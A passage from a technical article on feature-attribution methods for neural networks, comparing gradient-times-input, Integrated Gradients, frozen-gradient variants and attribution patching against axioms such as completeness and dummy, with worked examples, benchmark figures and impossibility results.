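At $(3,4)$, freezing the denominator and splitting the product equally gives $(2.04, 0.96)$. The scores add up to the correct total of 3, but $x_2$ gets almost a third of the credit for an output that never depends on it. A network that passes $x_1$ through directly gets $(3, 0)$. Real transformers are unlikely to undo their own normalization like this, but an auditor cannot take a nonzero score as proof that the model uses a feature.

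Sensitivity(a) fails in the opposite direction. If we move the baseline in the normalization example to $(3,0)$, only $x_2$ differs from the input $(3,4)$. The output falls from 1 at the baseline to 0.6 at the input, but $x_2$ scores zero because it acts only through the frozen norm. A token that changes only the attention weights also scores zero if those weights are frozen.

The four frozen-gradient approaches described above therefore do not guarantee implementation invariance, dummy, symmetry preservation or Sensitivity(a) for the original model. They satisfy linearity when the combined model runs two networks side by side and adds their outputs. Gradient-times-input still satisfies the four axioms it met on other networks and still fails completeness and Sensitivity(a). Integrated Gradients satisfies all six as long as the baseline avoids the problem at zero.

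Taimeskhanov and Garreau's argument does not directly cover the frozen methods, because a frozen method depends on how the network computes its function.

### Do frozen gradients give better scores?

Giving up an axiom might be worthwhile if the scores then predict the model's behavior better. Ali and colleagues tested this on nine datasets of text, images and molecules. In one test, they started from an empty input, added parts of the original from highest-scoring to lowest, and measured how quickly the probability of the correct answer rose. On SST-2 film reviews, gradient-times-input scored 0.847. Freezing only attention raised this to 0.855, freezing only normalization to 0.907, and freezing both to 0.908. Freezing both gave the best result on all nine datasets, though the gain was as small as 0.006 on handwritten digits.

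Achtibat and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the language model LLaMa 2-7b. They replaced the tokens in order of their scores, once starting with the highest and once with the lowest, and measured the gap between the resulting curves. A larger gap means the scores better separate important tokens from unimportant ones.

| Method | Film reviews | Next word on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | $-0.01$ | $-0.07$ |
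| Gradient-times-input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention weights and norms held constant | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Gradient-times-input was barely better than random scores, while Integrated Gradients was clearly better, so the two methods must rank tokens quite differently on this model. This contradicts the idea that methods meeting the axioms stay close to gradient-times-input in practice.

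The ranking of the other methods depends on the test. You et al. removed one token at a time from the input of BERT, an older language model, and correlated each method's scores with the change in output. On SST, the correlation was 0.52 for freezing attention weights, 0.22 for AttnLRP and $-0.05$ for Integrated Gradients. On longer film reviews from IMDB, the figures were 0.26, 0.25 and 0.00. Passing credit through the softmax therefore hurt in these tests, although it helped on LLaMa 2-7b.

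The poor result for Integrated Gradients is weak evidence against the method. The study divided each set of scores by its total so that the scores add up to 1, which reverses every sign when the total is negative. Removing single tokens also ignores interactions between tokens, which completeness takes into account.

### Comparisons with direct intervention

Researchers who study a language model's internals can check attributions by changing its activations. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, copy one component's activation from one run into the other, and record how the output changes. Repeating this for every component is slow, so they often use attribution patching, which multiplies the change in activation by the gradient. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) identifies this as gradient-times-input under another name, and as Integrated Gradients with a single step.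 The second prompt serves as the baseline.

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution patching with activation patching on eight language models. The models had to complete sentences such as "Then, Anna and Tom went to the shop. Anna gave a book to", where the right answer is "Tom". For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between attribution patching and activation patching was 0.006. Replacing the ordinary gradient with one that follows frozen-factor rules raised the correlation to 0.956. The improvement was smaller for attention layers.

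The new scores, called RelP, have the same problems with the axioms as the frozen methods. They also lose completeness relative to the second prompt, because the factors they hold constant differ between the two runs. In a separate test on a small model, Jafari and colleagues used RelP and a ten-step version of Integrated Gradients to find the units responsible for matching verbs to their subjects. The units each method selected reproduced the model's behavior about equally well, but RelP needed only one backward pass.

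*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that normalization does not explain attribution patching's errors. The study compared the original GPT-2 Small with two fine-tuned copies, one that worked without LayerNorm and one that kept it. Attribution patching was about equally inaccurate on all three, so RelP's advantage may come partly from its treatment of attention and activation functions.

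The errors can also be concentrated in a few components, as in GPT-2, where *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traced 80% of the error to four. Their errors were similar across prompts, so measuring a few components exactly can correct many later estimates. The approximation failed more broadly in π0.5, a model that controls robots. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between attribution patching's estimates and the measured effects ($r = 0.089$). Attribution patching predicted that changing directions in the instructions would have the largest positive effect, but the measured effect was negative.

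Integrated Gradients helps when the gradient is close to zero at the original activation, as in the saturation example. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives this as the reason for averaging gradients along the line between the two prompts. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for curvature but requires at least one extra backward pass.

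Attribution graphs are also incomplete, because they show what information attention moved but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N. The graph gave the word "National" little influence on the answer, "DAG", and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affected the attention weights. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain those weights.

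Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs with interventions. The influence of one unit on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first unit off in the real model. When they disturbed the frozen model and the real one in the same way, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The discrepancies grew over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization factors are the cause.

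The function $x_1/\|x\|$ shows how this can happen. At $(3,4)$, doubling $x_1$ raises the true output by 0.23, from 0.60 to 0.83. The frozen model predicts a rise of 0.6 because its denominator stays at 5, while the ordinary gradient predicts 0.384, which is closer. If we instead set $x_1$ to zero, the output falls by 0.6. The frozen model predicts this exactly, while the ordinary gradient predicts a fall of only 0.384.

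## Do the faults of gradient-times-input pass to every method that meets the axioms?

Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest that their theorem matters to anyone who uses attributions. If every method that meets the axioms gives scores similar to gradient-times-input, they may all share its known faults, "such as its tendency to behave like an edge detector". An edge detector traces the outlines in a picture without using a trained model, so an attribution that looks like its output may reveal little about the network.

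The theorem's bound is usually too loose to show which faults transfer, but affine models provide a better test. On an affine model, completeness, dummy and linearity force the scores to be $w_j(x_j - x'_j)$, which is gradient-times-input. Every method that satisfies these axioms and uses the same baseline therefore shares any fault that gradient-times-input has on affine models. Faults that appear only on models that are not affine may or may not transfer.

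### The randomization tests

The edge-detector complaint comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues' *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map is a picture of the scores for an image. They reasoned that an explanation of a network should change if the network loses what it has learned. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, then compared its saliency maps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

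Guided BackProp failed the weight test, but it does not meet the axioms, so its failure is no evidence against methods that do. Its maps stayed the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomized, and they were among the most similar to an edge detector's output. The method computes a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU, which violates the axioms for a model such as $-\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. When $z$ goes from a baseline of 0 to an input of 1, the output falls by 1, but Guided BackProp discards the negative gradient and gives $z$ a score of 0.

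The results for gradient-times-input and Integrated Gradients were mixed. In the maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of the Inception v3 network. The rank correlation between the scores before and after randomization stayed high when they ignored the signs, but with the signs included, it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

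An example with linear models shows how both results can be true. Suppose an image has many pixels, a fifth of them white (value 1) and the rest black (value 0). Take two linear models with independent random weights, each equally likely to be positive or negative. With a zero baseline, the axioms force pixel $j$'s score to be $w_jx_j$, so every black pixel scores zero in both models. The rank correlation between the two models' absolute scores is therefore about 0.98, even though their weights are independent. For the signed scores, it is 0.

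This fault transfers to every method that satisfies the three axioms, since they all give the same scores here. It comes from the factor $x_j - x'_j$, which copies the image into the map whatever the gradient is. But the fault is mostly in how people display and read the scores. The two models' signed scores are unrelated, as they should be, and the maps look alike only when one takes absolute values or looks at the outline.

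Adebayo and colleagues also found that edges can appear in an attribution map without the input factor. They analyzed a network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. Inside a uniform patch, all nine are in the same state, so the gradient is constant there and changes near edges. The plain gradient therefore outlines objects. These outlines describe the network accurately, because its output does respond differently near edges.

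Later work supports the view that the input factor caused the results on images. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) calculated Integrated Gradients with and without the factor $x_j - x'_j$. On an Inception network, maps from before and after randomization were about twice as similar in visual structure with the factor as without it. On BERT, classifying film reviews, both versions changed as soon as the first layer was randomized. Embeddings have no visible outline, and a token's score is a sum over many embedding dimensions, whose positive and negative scores tend to cancel. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing explanations with and without the factor.

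*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) repeated the label test on handwritten digits. A "3" was still visible in the gradient-times-input map of a network trained on random labels, but not in the map from a modified version of the method.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, explained why some other methods fail more badly. One common version of layer-wise relevance propagation passes only positive contributions backwards. Its maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were almost identical. Each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries, and long products of such matrices tend to lose information. For example,

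$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}^4=\begin{pmatrix}41&40\\40&41\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column shows how the credit for one class is split between two inputs. After one layer, the split is 2 to 1 for one class and 1 to 2 for the other. After four layers, the two splits are almost the same, so the choice of class hardly affects them.

Sixt and colleagues found that the ordinary gradient does not collapse in this way, so gradient-times-input does not have this fault. DeepLIFT does not have it either, because its rule allows positive and negative contributions to mix. The positive-only rule also breaks the axioms on a linear model. For $z_1 - z_2$ at $(2,1)$ with a zero baseline, it gives $(1,0)$, but the axioms require $(2,-1)$.

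### Saturation, shifted inputs and blind spots

Affine models cannot saturate, so the test on them does not show whether the saturation fault passes to other methods. Completeness rules the fault out in the saturation example, where gradient-times-input gives the only feature a score of 0 but every complete method must give it 1. With several features, however, completeness fixes only the sum of the scores. In the bicycle example, Integrated Gradients gives the wheels a score of 0, although no bicycle can exist without them.

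Another fault concerns how the data is encoded. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same images with values from $-1$ to 0. To cancel the shift $m$, they changed the bias of each first-layer unit from $b$ to $b - w\cdot m$, where $w$ is the unit's weights. The two networks therefore give the same output and gradient for every image.

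Gradient-times-input still gives different scores, because the second network's scores are $(x_j + m_j)\,\partial f/\partial x_j$. Any pixel with value 0 scores zero. Those are the black background pixels in the original encoding and the white digit pixels in the shifted one, so after the shift the digit loses its credit and the background can gain some.

One can choose the shift so that the scores form any picture. Setting $m_j = s_j/g_j - x_j$ gives pixel $j$ the score $s_j$ when its partial derivative $g_j$ is nonzero. Kindermans and colleagues used this idea with a hand-drawn cat.

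Integrated Gradients also failed their test when the baseline was zero for both networks. It passed when the baseline was a black image, which is 0 in the original encoding and $-1$ in the shifted one. They then added a checkerboard to every image. None of the Integrated Gradients baselines they tried changed to match this shift, and the checkerboard appeared in the attributions.

Shifting the baseline by the same amount as the input removes the problem, since $(x_j + m_j) - (x'_j + m_j) = x_j - x'_j$. This works for gradient-times-input as well as for Integrated Gradients, so the fault lies in the choice of baseline. Affine scale invariance, one of the additional axioms that single out Integrated Gradients, requires the baseline to shift with the input, but the six axioms do not because they hold the baseline fixed.

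Kindermans and colleagues also object that multiplying by the input excludes features whose value is 0. Every method that follows monotone paths similarly gives zero to any feature with the same value in the baseline and the input, whatever its gradient, because that feature never changes along the path. These methods include Integrated Gradients, Baseline Shapley and every other method that satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and non-decreasing positivity. The six axioms alone permit paths on which a feature leaves its baseline value and returns to it, which can give an unchanged feature credit.

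Suppose a model distinguishes a 3 from an 8 by checking that the left side is empty. Let $z_1$ be the ink on the right and $z_2$ the ink on the left, and let the score for "3" be $z_1(1 - z_2)$. A 3 is the input $(1,0)$. With the black baseline $(0,0)$, monotone path methods give $(1,0)$, so the gap on the left gets no credit, although filling it would reduce the output to zero. With the white baseline $(1,1)$, they give $(0,1)$, so the gap gets all the credit and the ink on the right gets none. Changing the baseline therefore changes which feature gets no credit. Averaging the attributions from the two baselines gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$.

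### What complete scores cannot reveal

Methods that meet the axioms also have a weakness that does not come from gradient-times-input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) considers people who use attributions to predict how a model would respond to a change. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether raising or lowering some figure would help, or a hospital may want to know whether a model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray.

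Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, where completeness can be relative to an average over several baselines. "Linear" here is weaker than the linearity axiom and means only that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature receives the score it would get from its own function alone. Every method that satisfies completeness, dummy and linearity meets this condition, because the three axioms fix the scores on such models.

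The theorem also assumes two things. First, the user asks what happens when feature $j$ moves by at most $\delta$, and some baseline values of that feature are more than $\delta$ away. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior in question near the input with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this when the behavior is also piecewise linear.

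Two models with a single feature show why the theorem holds:

$$f_0(z) = \begin{cases}1 - z/4 & z \le 0.8\\ z & z > 0.8\end{cases} \qquad\qquad f_1(z) = \begin{cases}1 + z/4 & z \le 0.8\\ 2 - z & z > 0.8\end{cases}$$

Both $f_0$ and $f_1$ output 1 at the baseline 0 and at the input 1, so every complete method gives them a score of 0. Yet between 0.8 and 1.2, $f_0$ rises and $f_1$ falls. Changing a model's output at the baseline can give it any other score without affecting its behavior near the input. A model that rises near the input can therefore have a negative score, and one that is flat there can have a large score.

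Now suppose the user has some rule for turning scores into an answer, possibly with the help of a coin flip. The rule must treat $f_0$ and $f_1$ alike, so it answers "falling" with the same probability $p$ for both. It is then right about $f_0$ with probability $1 - p$ and about $f_1$ with probability $p$. Bilodeau and colleagues define specificity as the probability of a correct answer in the worst case among models with one behavior, and sensitivity as the same probability for the other behavior. Their Theorem 3.3 states that

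$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Someone who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 0.5 for each, which also adds up to 1. "No better than random guessing" therefore describes what a user can guarantee without knowing more about the model. It does not mean that the scores mislead people half the time on networks used in practice.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both of the theorem's axioms, and the theorem limits what anyone can learn from their scores. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem differently, as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

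Gradient-times-input can tell $f_0$ from $f_1$, because their slopes at the input are 1 and $-1$. Here the axiomatic methods would do better if they were closer to gradient-times-input. Bilodeau and colleagues go further in Proposition 3.5, claiming that the gradient always detects whether a model is sensitive to input changes smaller than some $\delta$. This is true of any single model, but the proposition uses one $\delta$ for the whole class of models, while its proof chooses $\delta$ from the derivative of an individual model. The functions $K(z-1)^2$ are counterexamples. They all have slope zero at 1, like a constant function, but a large enough $K$ makes the output change a great deal within any fixed distance $\delta$ of 1.

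Limiting curvature removes these counterexamples and also helps complete methods. For a function of one feature, the forced score divided by $\Delta = x - x'$ is the average slope between baseline and input. If the curvature is at most $M$, this average differs from the slope at the input by at most $M|\Delta|/2$, so the two have the same sign whenever the slope at the input is larger than $M|\Delta|/2$ in absolute value. A curvature limit therefore both keeps a method close to gradient-times-input and makes its scores predictive of local behavior. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that limiting the slopes themselves is not enough.

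Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reach a similar conclusion about gradients. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the model's output at $x$ alone does not rule out. Gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions, even those with limited slopes, because one can change such a function's gradient at $x$ by altering it only in a tiny region around $x$, without changing its predictions on a finite sample. Gradients become informative if there is also a limit on how fast they can change.

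The results for SHAP, which averages Baseline Shapley over baselines drawn from the data, follow the same pattern. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative on decision trees of limited depth but uninformative when the depth is unlimited. It is uninformative even on sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth, where its scores clearly mean how far each tree's output is from its average. Gradients also fail on rich model classes, although they don't satisfy completeness, so completeness is not the only obstacle. But the definition of informativeness treats every model in the class as equally possible. Someone with good reason to think that training rarely produces a tiny spike exactly at $x$ can still learn something from a gradient.

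### Evidence from simple and trained models

Bilodeau and colleagues also ask how often a score has the wrong sign. They take the models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and compare the sign of a complete score at $x = 1$ with the sign of the slope. According to Proposition 3.10, the signs differ with a probability between 0.25 and 0.5 if the average of $X^n$ over the baselines $X$ lies between $\tfrac12$ and 1.

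The proof also assumes that the baselines average to zero, but the proposition does not state this assumption. Without it, the result can fail. For $n = 2$ and a single baseline of 0.8, the average of $X^2$ is 0.64, as required. The score is $0.36a - 0.2$ and the slope is $2a - 1$, so their signs differ only when $a$ is between 0.5 and about 0.56, which has a probability of about 2%.

Their experiments used five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and examined 20 inputs. They tested how well the scores predicted whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the true answers by varying each feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient and two other local methods sometimes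 did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

On tabular data, the poor results are partly due to how the experiments tested the effect of raising a feature. A high score was taken as evidence that raising the feature would increase the output. But on a linear model the score is $w_j(x_j - x'_j)$, whose sign matches that of $w_j$ only if the feature is above its baseline. The features had been rescaled to average zero, so with a zero baseline many values fell below it. This version of the test can therefore be close to random even on a linear model, where dividing the score by $x_j - x'_j$ would give the right answer every time. Using each feature's minimum value as its baseline avoids the problem, and this generally did better than a zero baseline in the experiments. The theorem is unaffected because it allows the user to interpret the scores in any way.

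Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, they calculate that roughly 20,000 evaluations would raise no false alarms and would detect more than 90% of the models whose output changes by over 1% when the pixels change by 5%. The calculation assumes that the output never changes faster than the input.

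Other researchers have responded by giving up the axioms. *Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the impossibility theorems as a main reason to design a method whose scores need not add up to a prediction. But the result for gradients shows that dropping this requirement, called completeness, does not by itself provide a guarantee.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) treat many attribution methods as ways of fitting a simple model to the network over some neighborhood. Bilodeau and colleagues describe this work as showing that methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients always have some neighborhood where the attribution does not match the model. Their own theorem is more specific, because it shows that the mismatch can occur in the neighborhood the user is asking about.

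The approximation view also makes the relation between gradient-times-input and Integrated Gradients easy to see. Suppose we want one list of slopes $w$ that is as close as possible to the network's gradient along the line from baseline to input, measured by

$$\int_0^1 \big\|\nabla f(x' + \alpha(x - x')) - w\big\|^2\,d\alpha.$$

The best choice is the average gradient along the line, which Integrated Gradients multiplies by $x - x'$. Gradient-times-input uses the gradient at the end of the line. The methods agree when the same slopes fit both the whole line and its end. Otherwise, the choice depends on which region the user cares about.

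### Three contradictions

Taimeskhanov and Garreau abandon the axioms for a different reason. They consider completeness and dummy too restrictive, and show that three natural-looking changes to the axioms lead to contradictions.

Earlier examples covered two of these changes. Removing the baseline from completeness fails on constant models, and making the dummy axiom local fails on models whose output is flat around the input, as in the saturation example.

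The third change adds strong symmetry, which requires interchangeable features to score equally even if their values differ. Let $f$ count how many of two features are at least zero, and take the baseline $(-2,-2)$ and the input $(1,-1)$. This function is the sum of two one-feature functions, so completeness, dummy and linearity force the scores $(1,0)$, but strong symmetry and completeness require $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

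One can add non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality to the axioms without contradiction, since Integrated Gradients satisfies them all. So Taimeskhanov and Garreau are too sweeping when they conclude that adding, strengthening or weakening an axiom seems inevitably to make the system incoherent.

### Attribution as an integral

Their alternative keeps linearity and replaces the other axioms with continuity in $f$, which means that if the largest difference between the outputs of $f_n$ and $f$ shrinks to zero, the scores for $f_n$ must approach the scores for $f$. For a linear method, this is equivalent to the Lipschitz condition in their theorem, so Integrated Gradients fails it.

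The construction starts with simple models that output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. With two features between 0 and 1, let the box be $(a,b]\times(c,d]$. Taimeskhanov and Garreau give feature 1 a score of $d - c$ if $x_1$ lies between $a$ and $b$, and 0 otherwise. Feature 2 scores $b - a$ if $x_2$ lies between $c$ and $d$, and 0 otherwise. Each feature's weight is the box's length along the other feature. If the box covers almost the whole range of feature 2, feature 1 mostly determines whether the input is inside, so it should get more credit.

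To explain a continuous model, divide the square into small boxes and approximate $f$ by a constant on each. By linearity, feature 1's score is the sum of the scores for the boxes, each multiplied by the value of $f$ there. Only the column of boxes containing $x_1$ contributes, and each box in it contributes its value times its height. As the boxes shrink, the sum becomes an integral, and the same reasoning applies to feature 2:

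$$\phi(x, f) = \left(\int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\,dy,\ \int_0^1 f(t, x_2)\,dt\right).$$

Each score is a feature's partial dependence, which is the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the other varies over its whole range. The table gives the scores at the input $(1,1)$, with a zero baseline in the last column.

| Model | Partial dependence | Sum of scores | Change in output from baseline |
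|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ (constant) | $(c, c)$ | $2c$ | $0$ |
| $z_1$ | $(1, \tfrac12)$ | $\tfrac32$ | $1$ |
| $z_1 + z_2$ | $(\tfrac32, \tfrac32)$ | $3$ | $2$ |
| $z_1z_2$ | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ | $1$ | $1$ |

The first two rows violate the dummy axiom because they give nonzero scores to features that don't affect the model's output. The first three rows violate completeness. The last row agrees with Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley, but only at this input. At $(1, \tfrac12)$, partial dependence gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac14)$, which sums to $\tfrac34$, while the output is $\tfrac12$.

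Other choices of scores for the boxes give other methods. In general, feature $j$'s score is

$$\phi_j(x, f) = \int f\,d\mu_{j,x},$$

where the measure $\mu_{j,x}$ assigns a weight, possibly negative, to each region of the cube. For a linear model without an intercept, one choice recovers the coefficients. It sets all the other features to zero and integrates $2f$ along feature $j$'s range, which gives $2\int_0^1 w_jy\,dy = w_j$. Adding a constant $b$ to the model changes this score to $w_j + 2b$. For a ReLU network and nonnegative weights, the integral becomes a sum over the network's linear pieces, in which each piece contributes its weight times the output of its linear formula at its center of mass.

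The framework is compatible with both the dummy axiom and completeness. Subtracting the model's average output over the whole square from both partial dependence scores restores the dummy axiom, so the model $z_1$ gets $(\tfrac12, 0)$ at $(1,1)$. Baseline Shapley also fits the framework, and it satisfies all six axioms. The framework excludes methods that use gradients. It leaves the choice of measure to the analyst, along with most of the questions that the axioms were supposed to settle.

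Partial dependence also keeps some of the behavior that critics dislike in gradient-times-input. On a linear model with intercept $b$, feature $j$'s score is

$$w_j\big(x_j - \tfrac12\big) + \Big(b + \tfrac12\sum_k w_k\Big).$$

The term in large brackets is the same for every feature, so the ranking is the one the axioms force with a uniform gray baseline, and the input factor remains. Partial dependence also doesn't show how a model responds to small changes. With a single feature, it returns the model's output at the input, so it gives both the rising model $f_0$ and the falling model $f_1$ a score of 1.
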